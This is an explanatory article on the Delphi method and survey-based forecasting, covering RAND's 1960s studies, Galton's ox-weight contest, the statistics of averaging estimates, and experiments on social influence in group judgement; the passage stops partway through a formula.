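# Expert and public opinion surveys as forecasts: the Delphi method and the track record of averaged judgement

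## What it means to forecast by survey

Forecasting by survey means asking a number of people what they expect and taking one figure, usually the middle answer or the average, as the forecast. Governments and companies do this for questions that no tested theory can answer, such as when a technology will arrive, how fast an economy will grow or how likely a war is. The best-known organised form is the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions anonymously over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. It originated at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force.

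In 1963 Olaf Helmer, a logician at RAND, and Theodore Gordon, a consultant there, sent a panel of experts a list of 49 possible scientific breakthroughs. One item was "Reliable weather forecasts". They asked each panellist to spread a probability over periods running from 1965 to beyond 2013 (Gordon and Helmer, 1964, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*). From each answer they worked out the year by which that person gave the breakthrough an even chance. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975. A quarter of the panel put the date before 1972, and another quarter put it after 1988.

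The survey's date for the weather item, 1975, is the year of even odds, so a panellist who named it thought a later arrival just as likely as an earlier one. Gordon and Helmer also asked several panels for the year by which they felt 90% sure of an event. Those years were typically about 1.8 times as far off as the even-odds years, which for the weather item would mean the mid-1980s. Another panel estimated the probability of another major war, with a median of 10% within ten years. For 25 years, the report has 25% in its summary and 20% in its later comments. A different panel estimated quantities, including a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000.

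### Why planners turned to opinion

Researchers at RAND did not think opinion was as good as theory, but Gordon and Helmer reasoned that governments were making long-term plans anyway. People can predict the next day fairly well, and a family or a firm can budget for a year. Over five to ten years, it usually works to assume that current trends will continue. Trends are unreliable beyond that, yet governments still set up universities, rebuild cities and order weapons that will be used decades later, and every such decision includes a forecast, even if nobody states it. Gordon and Helmer argued that since planners could not avoid relying on intuition, they should at least collect it systematically from people who knew the field.

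In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) described the alternative to relying on expert judgement as giving up and waiting until social science could handle its problems as confidently as physics does. He added that mathematical models also depend on judgement, because someone has to choose the inputs, decide whether the model applies to the case and interpret the results.

Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already made the philosophical case in 1959, in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, which concerns the logic of explanation and prediction. In an exact science the two have the same structure. An astronomer can derive last year's eclipse or next year's from the laws of motion and the positions of the sun, earth and moon. The first derivation counts as an explanation and the second as a prediction only because one eclipse has already happened and the other hasn't.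 Many philosophers of the time took this symmetry as the model for all science.

Helmer and Rescher argued that in the inexact sciences the conditions for a sound prediction differ from those for a sound explanation. In the RAND edition (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, 1960), these sciences include engineering and medicine as well as most of the social sciences. Generalisations in such fields have exceptions, so an event seldom follows strictly from them. But as *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement* (Aligica and Herritt, 2009) reconstructs the argument, a prediction does not need a strict derivation, which leaves room for local, tacit and personal knowledge. A physician who has seen hundreds of similar patients may foresee that one of them will recover badly without being able to say which law makes it so. On Helmer and Rescher's view, a forecaster may use the physician's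 judgement as evidence about the outcome.

The argument establishes that expert judgement may count as evidence, but not how much weight it should get. The physician is a more favourable example than the panellist, because a physician learns within weeks whether a hunch was right, many times a year. A panellist who in 1963 gave a date for reliable weather forecasts had made few predictions of that kind before and would wait a decade or more to learn how this one turned out.

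Norman Dalkey, who developed the Delphi method with Helmer, ranked the material that reaches a decision-maker by the evidence behind it in *The Delphi Method* (1969). Knowledge is highly confirmed, like the experimental results of physics or the everyday fact that unsupported objects fall. Speculation has little or no evidence behind it. Opinion is the broad category in between, with some basis for belief but too little to count as knowledge. Dalkey added that an opinion has a middling chance of being true, so anyone who acts on one accepts a fair chance that it is false.

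Dalkey was arguing against two habits among analysts. Some dismissed everything short of knowledge as mere speculation. Others did their calculations with the solid material and left the rest to the "judgment" or "wisdom" of whoever had to decide. Dalkey thought these were flattering names for opinion, and suggested that wisdom might be "opinion with charisma". If judgment and wisdom were opinion, one could study them and perhaps improve them.

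Dalkey conceded that nobody can measure where a statement lies on this scale. He placed long-range forecasting at least within the area of opinion "and possibly worse". The final list of breakthroughs in the 1964 study illustrates the problem, since it begins with the cheap desalination of sea water and ends with the use of telepathy in communications, and one chart shows both on the same timeline. Agreement among the experts does not settle which kind of statement a forecast is. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, observed that equally competent people tend to diverge on matters of opinion, but that uniform answers are not necessarily solid.

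### What the survey was meant to replace

In the 1960s, a decision-maker who wanted a view of the future could already consult what Dalkey called the "Advice Community", the many consultants, academics and in-house advisers who served government and industry. When their advice conflicted, one remedy was to pick a single adviser, for reasons that Dalkey said ranged from personal friendship to professional lustre. This gave a clear answer by hiding the disagreement.

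The other common remedy was a committee. Dalkey drew on two decades of work by psychologists, who had found that the member who talks most tends to sway the group, and that how much members sway it does not correlate significantly with their competence in the problem. Much of the talk is also irrelevant, and members' wish to agree pushes them towards compromise. Helmer listed some of the same faults and added that people are reluctant to abandon an opinion they have stated in public. Anonymous questionnaires were meant to address these faults in particular.

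Another kind of forecaster was the visionary, a writer or speaker who draws a picture of the future from personal insight. Helmer wanted planners to replace "haphazard intuitive gambles" with craftsmanlike analysis. *Our Future History*, an account from the Institute for the Future, which Helmer co-founded in 1968, describes Delphi panels taking over from isolated futurists by playing "operational games". This account wrongly combines two separate techniques. In the games in Helmer's paper, experts act out the parts of decision-makers, whereas the Delphi method in its simplest form eliminates group activity among the experts.

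Visionaries also continued to make forecasts. *The Futurists*, a 1966 essay in *Time*, includes the Delphi method alongside trend extrapolation, computer models and the written scenarios of the defence analyst Herman Kahn. The forecasters in the essay admitted that they could not predict when pure inventions would appear. Gordon and Helmer said much the same of their own study, which could narrow down the dates of developments people already anticipated but could not identify unexpected ones.

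The case for surveys rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a group's average beats individual judgement. Arithmetic nearly guarantees that the average does at least as well as a member picked at random, but beating the best member is much harder. In a RAND study, *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Brown (1973) scored 31 people on their probability forecasts once the outcomes were known. Four of them outscored the group's consensus: undergraduates in history and economics, and graduate students in counsellor education and opera. It is hard to see how anyone would have picked them out beforehand.

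The other claim is that structured rounds, with a summary of the group's answers between them, beat a simple average of independent estimates. Dalkey asked whether the rounds added anything to "mere" pooling. Showing that Delphi beats a committee doesn't answer this, because in the RAND experiments the median of separate estimates also beat face-to-face discussion more often than not. In 1967 Dalkey knew of no case in which anyone had used Delphi to support a specific policy decision, so he knew of no direct comparison with ordinary advice.

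### How to judge a forecast

Testing either claim requires a few statistical measures. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people say 1970, 1972, 1975, 1988 and 2010, the median is 1975, but the mean is 1983 because the one late answer raises it. Technology panels usually report the median for this reason, and because some panellists answer "never", which cannot be averaged.

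The interquartile range spans the middle half of the answers. For those five it runs from 1972 to 1988, a width of 16 years, the same as for the real weather panel. It measures how much the panellists disagree, not how unsure each of them is. If ten panellists all said the event had an even chance of happening by 1975, the interquartile range would be zero, even though each of them saw a 50% chance of a later date.

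Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 100 events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70 occur. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of an expert who saw a 70% chance of an influenza pandemic. The expert would be surprised if none came, but that alone would not make the forecast indefensible. When researchers do have many forecasts, they often find that people are overconfident. In Brown's experiment, the true answers tended to fall in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, the regions they had thought unlikely.

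The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For *N* forecasts *p* with outcomes *o*,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The war panel's median of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, because no third world war occurred in the following ten years. A forecast of 0% would have scored a perfect 0, but few people would conclude that there was no risk in 1964. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecast gave the right probability.

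None of these measures can score the 1963 panel's forecast about reliable weather forecasting. GAO (1978), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, came out three years after the panel's median date. It found the National Weather Service's short-range forecasts of rain and temperature acceptable on a national average, but its long-range forecasts far short of useful to planners. Whether the panel was right depends on what "reliable" meant and how many days ahead the panellists had in mind, and the question specified neither. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the date of something that could only happen gradually.

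Even when the question is clear and the answer is known, a forecaster's score means little without a benchmark. In a town where it rains on 30 days in every 100, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but is no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A colleague says 90% on 20 of the days, 18 of them wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 are wet. The colleague is just as well calibrated but scores 0.12, where lower is better. The daily "30%" is the benchmark because anyone could make that forecast without skill, and the colleague's skill is measured by the improvement on it, here about 43%. Science Musings (1986), a science column, graded the National Weather Service in this way and found its next-day predictions only 20 or 30 per cent better than guesses from climatological averages.

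Forecasts of quantities also need a benchmark, and the simplest is "no change". If unemployment stands at 5.0%, a panel forecasts 5.4% and the outcome is 5.1%, the panel has missed by 0.3 points, whereas repeating the current figure would have missed by 0.1.

The natural benchmark for anything that grows steadily is a continued trend. Gordon and Helmer's population panel deliberately departed from it because they expected birth control and limits on the food supply to slow growth. They forecast 5.1 billion people for 2000, 65% above the 1963 figure. Constant growth of 2% a year, roughly the pace of the early 1960s, would have given about 6.4 billion, which is closer to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But continuing that growth to 2100 gives about 47 billion people, against the panel's 8 billion, and over that longer period the panel's reasons for expecting a slowdown look far better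 than the trend.

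## Why an average of many estimates beats most single estimates

In 1906 visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and discarded 13 as defective or illegible. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the median of the other 787 guesses was 1,207 lb, 0.8% above the actual weight of 1,198 lb.

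Both published weights were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found a median guess of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb, so the median was 11 lb too high. Judging by Galton's table of the guesses, only about one competitor in nine came closer. After Galton's article appeared, R. H. Hooker wrote that he would have liked to see the mean as well, and Galton replied that it was 1,197 lb, exactly the corrected weight.

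Galton preferred the median, because a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too low or too high. James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), which made the contest famous, praises the mean, and *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* on Overcoming Bias objects that people now tell Surowiecki's story as if it were Galton's. Karl Pearson, Galton's biographer, argued in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that the cards could yield a better estimate than the median. The median and mean differ because, although about 55% of competitors guessed too high, those who guessed too low tended to miss by more. This pulled the mean down to the true weight, though nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

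Galton supposed that the average competitor could judge an ox about as well as the average voter can judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that in Cornwall, where such contests were popular, the great majority of entrants were probably butchers, farmers or other cattle men, who estimated weights as part of their business. If so, Galton's crowd was more like the physician with hundreds of past patients than a panel guessing at the distant future. The contest was also a single question, which a group can answer well by luck.

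In a RAND study, *The Prediction of Social and Technological Events*, Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick (1950) compared individual and pooled predictions on many questions about the future. The pooled predictions were right more often than the typical individual's. Dalkey later summarized RAND's early work of this kind. The precision and definiteness of a prediction gave some indication of whether it would succeed, and people with better scores on a standard achievement test had a small edge, but both effects largely disappeared once the researchers combined the estimates. The Kaplan study is evidence for pooling rather than for the Delphi method, since Dalkey and Helmer added feedback between rounds only in 1953. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) mistakenly counts it among Delphi's successes.

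### What arithmetic guarantees

Part of this advantage can be proved without an experiment. The median of a group's estimates is always at least as close to the truth as half of those estimates. If the truth lies above the median, every estimate at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and those estimates make up at least half the group. If the truth lies below the median, the same holds for the estimates at or above it. When the estimates fall on both sides of the truth, the median generally beats more than half of them, because it is also closer than some of the estimates on the other side of the truth.

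Dalkey called it a near-tautology, and a very weak statement, that the median or mean estimate serves at least as well as one expert picked at random. The claim assumes that nobody can tell the better experts from the worse. In his 1967 paper, he listed a companion tautology that he said people usually overlook, that a group has at least as much misinformation as any of its members. Whether pooling brings out the information or the misinformation depends on the method.

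For the mean there is an exact identity:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − spread of their estimates

The spread here is the variance, the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. If three people estimate 10, 14 and 24 when the truth is 14, their errors are −4, 0 and 10, and the squared errors, 16, 0 and 100, average 38.67. The mean estimate is 16, so the estimates lie 6, 2 and 8 away from it, and the variance is the average of 36, 4 and 64, or 34.67. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves 4, which is the squared error of the mean estimate, since 16 misses the truth by 2.

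The identity holds for any numbers. Each person's error is the difference between the estimate and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging over the group removes the cross term, because differences from a mean always add up to zero. Since the spread cannot be negative, the squared error of the mean cannot exceed the average squared error of the members, and the two are equal only if everyone gives the same answer. In Galton's contest the mean had no error, so the competitors' average squared error was all spread. Its square root was about 62 lb, or 5% of the ox's weight.

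The mean of several estimates can have a smaller squared error than the individual estimates have on average, yet still be less accurate than most of them, including the best. If the true value is 14, and four people say 14 while a fifth says 44, the mean is 20. Its squared error is 36, while the five people's squared errors average 180. But four of the five people were exactly right, and so was the median.

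Over many questions, the average can beat even the best forecaster if the others are not too much worse. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with typical sizes of 10 and 15. The typical error of their average is half the square root of 10² + 15², or 9.0, which is smaller than either forecaster's. If the second forecaster's typical error is 20, the average's is 11.2, and the first forecaster alone does better. A plain average of two such forecasters beats the better one only when the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large.

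Clemen's annotated bibliography *Combining forecasts* (1989) describes a review by J. Scott Armstrong of eight applications in which combining forecasts cut the error by between 0% and 23.4%. Combining two methods cut it by 6.6% on average. Clemen also lists exceptions. Bohara, McNown and Batts found that a combination of macroeconomic forecasts can do worse than a single forecast that is much more precise than the rest. In Brandt and Bessler's study of hog prices, a simple average came a close second to the best statistical model, even though it included an expert whose forecasts were worse than a naive forecast.

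The identity also applies to probabilities, because the Brier score is a squared error. Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, state as a general finding that the average of several judges' probabilities is better than the individual estimates. They predicted that averages would be especially informative when the judges' estimates are conditionally independent, meaning that once the outcome is known, one judge's estimate doesn't help predict another's.

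### Bracketing, and why people undervalue averaging

Squared error weights large misses more than in proportion to their size, so averaging estimates that disagree always produces a gain. With plain distance from the truth, averaging produces a gain only if the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. Suppose the truth is 14 again. If two people say 10 and 24, they miss by 4 and 10, an average of 7, but their mean of 17 misses by only 3 because their errors partly cancel. If they say 20 and 24, both are too high. They miss by 6 and 10, an average of 8, and their mean of 22 also misses by 8.

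Two estimates bracket the truth when one is too high and the other too low. Larrick and Soll (2006) named this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* and tested whether people understand it. Participants judged how accurate the average of two people's estimates would be, working from summary figures on each person's past accuracy, individual estimates, or a general description. Many concluded that the average would be only as accurate as the two people are on average. That is true if both always err on the same side, but if they bracket the truth even occasionally, the averaged estimate does better. Fewer participants made this mistake when bracketing was more frequent or was presented in a way that made it easier to see.

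Someone who mistakenly believes that averaging a good estimate with a poor one yields a middling one will try to find the better expert and ignore the other. This beats averaging only if the better expert is much better and one can tell which of the two it is. Dalkey's data show how hard it can be to tell. He scored students on twenty questions each, and the worst were off by an average factor of about 8, the best by about 1.6. When he randomly assigned the same answers to imaginary students, their scores looked much like the real ones, though with fewer very bad scores and possibly fewer very good ones. He concluded that people differ in ability, but that chance heavily masks the differences.

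### Shared error

Estimates fall on both sides of the truth less often when people make the same mistakes. Economists who work from the same statistics, or engineers trained on the same textbooks, tend to be too high or too low together. This shared error limits how accurate the average can be, however many people take part.

Suppose each person's error has variance *s*², and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The sum of *n* errors has a variance made up of *n* individual variances, *s*² each, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, *r* × *s*² each. Dividing by *n*² gives

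variance of the mean = *s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the group grows. With a typical individual error of *s* = 10, the typical error of the mean is as follows.

| Number of people | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

With no correlation, going from ten people to a thousand cuts the error by a factor of ten. At *r* = 0.3, it cuts the error only from 6.1 to 5.5. A crowd of any size with a correlation of 0.3 is at most as accurate as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent people. Clemen and Winkler worked out this idea of "equivalent independent experts" in 1985. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If everybody is always too optimistic, the average keeps all of that bias in addition to the error the formula gives.

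Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, a blog review of research on expert prediction, provides figures for a rough check of the benefit of averaging. Professors, students and online workers predicted how different incentives would affect people's performance in an experiment. Individual professors had an average error of 169 and individual undergraduates 187, compared with about 416 for random guessing. Averaging five professors' predictions reduced the error to 114, and averaging twenty reduced it to 99. For undergraduates, the figures were 115 and 95.

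The professors' drop from 169 to 114 implies a correlation of about 0.32 between their errors. The formula then gives an error of 100 for twenty professors, against the actual 99. The undergraduates' figures imply a correlation of about 0.22 and an error of 96 for twenty, against the actual 95. The formula strictly concerns squared errors, so the close fit may be partly luck, but it explains why twenty undergraduates did slightly better than twenty professors despite being individually worse. The undergraduates' errors had less in common. Most of the gain came from the first few people added, and even an unlimited number of professors would have brought the error down only to about 95.

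### Group size and bias in the RAND experiments

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, about 300 factual questions, compared with Galton's one. The questions included how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The researchers chose questions whose answers they could look up and the students could estimate but not recall. Dalkey thought that forecasts of real events behaved like these estimates, but he wanted better-controlled tests before relying on that.

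To measure the effect of group size, Dalkey drew groups at random from the collected answers and measured how far their medians were from the truth. The average error was still falling at 29 people, the largest group in the experiments. The medians of two such groups also agreed more closely as the groups got larger. This agreement does not by itself show that the medians were accurate, because two groups drawn from one pool of students share the same errors and may agree on a wrong answer. He also pointed out that real advisory groups are probably never random draws from all the available experts.

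The students' estimates of the same quantity often differed by a factor of 10,000. They bunched at the low end with a long tail of huge values, but their logarithms followed a bell curve, a pattern called log-normal. Dalkey inferred that the students were thinking about the rough size of the answer, in ratios, as much as about the exact number.

The ordinary mean is a poor summary of answers like these. Suppose five people put the number of telephones at 100,000, 500,000, 1 million, 5 million and 100 million. The last answer lifts the mean to 21 million, while the median is 1 million. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms and converting back, is 1.9 million. It suits positive quantities that people judge by order of magnitude, and unlike the median, it partly reflects how far out each answer lies. The median is safer when a few answers may be absurd, and it was slightly more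 accurate in Dalkey's data. For Galton's ox, the choice mattered little because most guesses lay within a few per cent of each other.

Dalkey also checked how much of the groups' error was due to chance. If the answers were a random sample from a distribution centred on the truth, the group's error would depend only on the spread and number of answers. He calculated that expected error for groups of 14. The actual errors were larger, in roughly constant proportion to the spread, and he concluded that the answers contained "an appreciable amount of bias". This bias is the shared error in the formula. It was smaller in a study by Robert Campbell, a doctoral student who had other students forecast 16 economic indices. Dalkey suggested that economic forecasters have more information, but he thought Campbell had too few cases to settle the question.

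Dalkey had another possible explanation, which was that a person who gives a single number hides how unsure they are. When he asked students for a low, a middle and a high estimate and combined the resulting distributions, the result was on average three times as wide as the spread of single answers. Measured against this wider spread, the median's errors were about as large as sampling alone would produce. If he was right, the spread of a panel's answers badly understates its uncertainty, though the median's error is the same size under either explanation.

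Groups still tended to be somewhat less accurate when their members disagreed more. On the almanac questions, the correlation between a group's spread and its error was 0.26. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, put 40 short-range predictions to eight groups of about twenty people and found a significantly stronger link. This is consistent with the identity, in which a larger spread makes the mean better for a given average individual error. In practice, people disagree most on hard questions, where their individual errors are larger too.

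### What happens when people see each other's answers

If averaging works because errors differ, then letting people see one another's estimates could make the average less accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, tested this with 144 participants, who estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw their group's average answer for a third of the questions, every member's answer for another third, and no one else's answers for the rest.

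When people saw one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not improve. Participants also became more confident without good reason. Because the range of answers had narrowed, the truth more often lay near its edge or outside it, so the answers gave an outsider a worse idea of where the truth might be.

Suppose the three people who estimated 10, 14 and 24 each see the mean of 16 and move three quarters of the way towards it, to 14.5, 15.5 and 18. The mean is still 16 and its squared error is still 4. The average squared error of the individuals has dropped from 38.67 to 6.17, so they are far more accurate on average. But all three estimates are now above the true value of 14, which lay inside the original range. Their close agreement would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of accuracy.

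Gürçay and colleagues were surprised by Lorenz and colleagues' result, since earlier studies of the Delphi method had found gains from feedback. They suspected that numbers without reasons were not enough. They gave 16 questions to students at the University of Pennsylvania, with more than 90 students in each of three conditions. In one condition, students worked alone and answered twice. In the other two, they answered once, discussed the question for 90 seconds in an online chat with a group of eight to ten, and answered again. They could also see the group's first estimates and each member's confidence. The researchers paid students in one discussion condition for their own accuracy and those in the other for the accuracy of the group's median.

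People working alone did no better on their second try on any question. After discussion, individuals' estimates improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions in both payment conditions. The median individual error for the population of London, then about 7.8 million, fell from 4.8 million to 2.2 million. Discussion did not help on some questions, such as the share of Americans who have a pet.

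These scores measure the errors of individuals, and the example above shows that individual errors can shrink a great deal while the group's mean stays the same. They therefore do not contradict the finding of Lorenz and colleagues, which concerned the collective estimate. The London figures suggest that people did more than converge. Before the discussion, the median error was exactly what a guess of 3 million would give. If most people start far too low, moving towards the middle of the group cannot on its own bring them much closer to the truth, so someone in the chat probably had better information.

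Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that a group's average can improve without discussion when people see each other's estimates, provided that those who start closer to the truth revise theirs less. The larger revisions by the less accurate people then move the mean towards the truth. In the example, if the person who said 14 keeps that estimate while the other two move halfway to the mean of 16, the estimates become 13, 14 and 20, and their mean improves slightly to 15.67.

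When members of a group see each other's estimates, the effect on the group's accuracy depends on who sees whose. In experiments, the group's estimate reliably improved in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts. In centralised networks, where everyone could see one person's estimate, the group tended to move towards that person's answer, and its error was more likely to grow. A committee with one dominant talker resembles the centralised network, whereas the summary sent to a Delphi panel between rounds puts no member in that central position.

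## How a Delphi panel is run

Dalkey defined the Delphi method by three features, each meant to counter a fault of committees: anonymous answers, several rounds with feedback that the organisers control, and a group answer calculated from the individual ones.

Anonymity keeps any one member from dominating the panel by talking the most or having the most senior title, because panellists learn what the others think but not who thinks it. They can also change their minds without embarrassment, since the others don't know what they answered last time. The organisers know who gave each answer, so they can follow one person's answers from round to round.

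Controlled feedback limits irrelevant talk, which Dalkey called "noise". Panellists communicate only through the organisers, who send back summary figures and sometimes a selection of reasons. This gives the organisers a good deal of influence, since they choose which reasons to pass on, how to word them and when to end the questioning.

Delphi organisers take the median of the last round as the group's answer and do not seek unanimity. Dalkey thought this would lower the pressure to conform, since a panellist who still disagrees remains in the distribution. A committee usually has to produce one statement that everybody can sign, and experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown how badly group pressure can distort a person's judgement.

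Gordon and Helmer conceded that feedback still exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure". Helmer's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967, listed by RAND under Helmer-Hirschberg) describes a version in which panellists whose answers lie outside the interquartile range are invited to defend or reconsider them, while those inside it need do nothing. Moving towards the middle is therefore the easiest way to avoid writing a justification, so some convergence would occur even if nobody had learned anything.

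### The bombing study

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the first application of the method in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, about ten years after they ran it. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount, and which industries it should target. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. The article dates RAND's secret report to November 1951, although Dalkey later gave 1953 as the year he and Helmer introduced feedback.

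The experts answered five questionnaires about a week apart (Brown, 1968, *Delphi Process*). After the first, the researchers interviewed each expert and asked how they had arrived at their estimate of the number of bombs and how it broke down by industry. Interviews after the third questionnaire cleared up ambiguities. The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. heise online reports that the final estimates ran from 167 to 360, or about 2 to 1, but Brown gives the final ratio as about 3 to 1.

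The experts came close to agreeing on how many bombs to drop, but not on which industries to target. Their lists of industries remained quite different and had only steel in common. The interviews also make it hard to tell why the estimates converged. An expert who has to break a total down by industry may revise it because doing so exposes a mistake, regardless of what the other six think.

### The standard four rounds

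By 1968 RAND had a standard form of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. Brown illustrated it with the question of how many people would be alive in 2000, a simplified version of one Gordon and Helmer had asked their population panel.

In the first round, panellists give an estimate and rate their own competence on the question from 1 to 4, with 1 for the questions they know most about. The organisers calculate the median and interquartile range of the estimates. In the second round, panellists see both figures, can revise their estimates, and give their reasons. In a panel on future population, those who expected a low figure cited birth control, rising prosperity, better education in developing countries, and deaths from war and disease. Those who expected a high one cited medical progress, resistance to birth control, better farming, and a world government that would distribute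 food efficiently.

In the third round, the panellists see the new median and range with the reasons on both sides, and say which arguments they find unconvincing and why. In the fourth, they read a summary of these objections, give a final estimate and, if necessary, rate themselves again. The median of the final estimates is the group's answer.

So an argument gets one written reply before the panellists give their final answers. If panellists want facts, such as the growth rate over the past 50 years, the organisers can have a "resource analyst" look them up and send the answer to everyone. Brown warned that this becomes cumbersome when there are many questions.

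### Following one forecast through the 1964 study

Real studies were less orderly than this. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of the 82 worked at RAND, 7 were RAND consultants and 40 had no connection with it, including 6 Europeans. Just over half therefore had ties to RAND, and they probably shared more assumptions, and so more errors, than experts drawn from many places.

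The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and the study took most of a year. On average, only 14 or 15 people per panel returned each questionnaire. Everybody received all six panels' questionnaires, and some chose to answer other panels' as well as their own. The organisers counted these extra answers.

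Gordon and Helmer first asked the science panel to name inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They hoped that thinking about the world's needs might bring some discontinuous advances to mind. They then cut the suggestions to 49 items, and the panel estimated dates for these in the second questionnaire.

The organisers judged that the panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items. One of these was reliable weather forecasts, although its interquartile range was 16 years wide. In the third questionnaire they gave the consensus on that item as "Not within 5 but within 35 years" and invited panellists who strongly disagreed to say so. From the other 39 items they picked 17 that they thought deserved more work and dropped the other 22. They also added a few new suggestions from panellists, and the final chart had 31 items. The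 organisers' view of what was interesting therefore strongly influenced which forecasts the study produced.

One of the 17 items concerned drugs that alter personality. Its forecast changed as follows.

| Questionnaire | Wording of the item | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Popular use of personality control drugs | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| Third | Widespread, socially accepted use of such drugs, excluding narcotics, to produce specific psychological reactions | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
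| Fourth | Widespread and widely accepted use of drugs, excluding narcotics and alcohol, to produce specific personality changes | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The median moved 67 years closer in about four months, though the starting figure may exaggerate the change. The starting median and upper quartile were both 2050, so about a quarter of the answers were exactly that year. The last dated period on the form ended in 2013, so the organisers may have used 2050 to mean "later".

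More than the wording changed between rounds. In the third questionnaire, panellists read that opinions diverged, possibly because people had interpreted the question differently. They also had to give the years of 50% and 90% probability instead of spreading probability over periods. In the fourth, they read that the majority expected the development by 2000, while the minority thought it would take 50 years or more because research had barely begun and hostile public reaction would cause delays. Some panellists had also dropped out and others had joined.

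The only argument in this last questionnaire was for a later date, yet the median moved 17 years earlier. The panellists may have followed the reported majority or found the new wording easier to satisfy, or the panel may have had different members. Gordon and Helmer had too small a sample to tell. They conjectured that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, and were even less sure what had moved the median. They still included the result in their sketch of the world of 1984, in which such drugs are widely used and widely accepted.

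The pattern was different for another item, the chemical control of hereditary defects. Its median went from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the interquartile range shrank from 51 years to 26 and then to 20. The minority argued for a later date because the treatment would require intervention in the embryo, which nobody could reach without first developing gestation outside the womb. Here too the argument for delay had little visible effect. The upper quartile fell from 2015 to 2010, though it should have risen if the argument had persuaded many people.

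### Two regularities in the answers

For four of the panels, Gordon and Helmer compared the first and last interquartile ranges of every question answered more than once. The final range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first, with ratios of 0.60 for the science panel, 0.61 for weapons, 0.63 for space and 0.73 for automation. The examples they used to illustrate the method converged much more than most, with ratios of 0.30 for the drugs item and 0.39 for hereditary defects.

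Even five-eighths may be too high, because they didn't pursue some of the less important questions on which the first answers had diverged widely. Other questions remained unsettled after several rounds. Two panels estimated when there would be a direct link between the human brain and a computer. The science panel's median was 2020, with an interquartile range from 1990 to "never", and the automation panel's was 2010, with a range from 1985 to 2600.

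*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) summarised later RAND experiments in which opinions also converged in most cases, mainly between the first and second rounds. Organisers who want convergence therefore have a practical reason to stop after two rounds, as many later surveys did.

The other regularity concerns how disagreement grows with distance. In the final answers the interquartile range was, on average, about as wide as the median date was far away, and the median lay about a third of the way along it. If the median is *x* years ahead, the lower quartile is therefore *x* − *x*/3 and the upper quartile *x* + 2*x*/3:

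interquartile range ≈ from 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead

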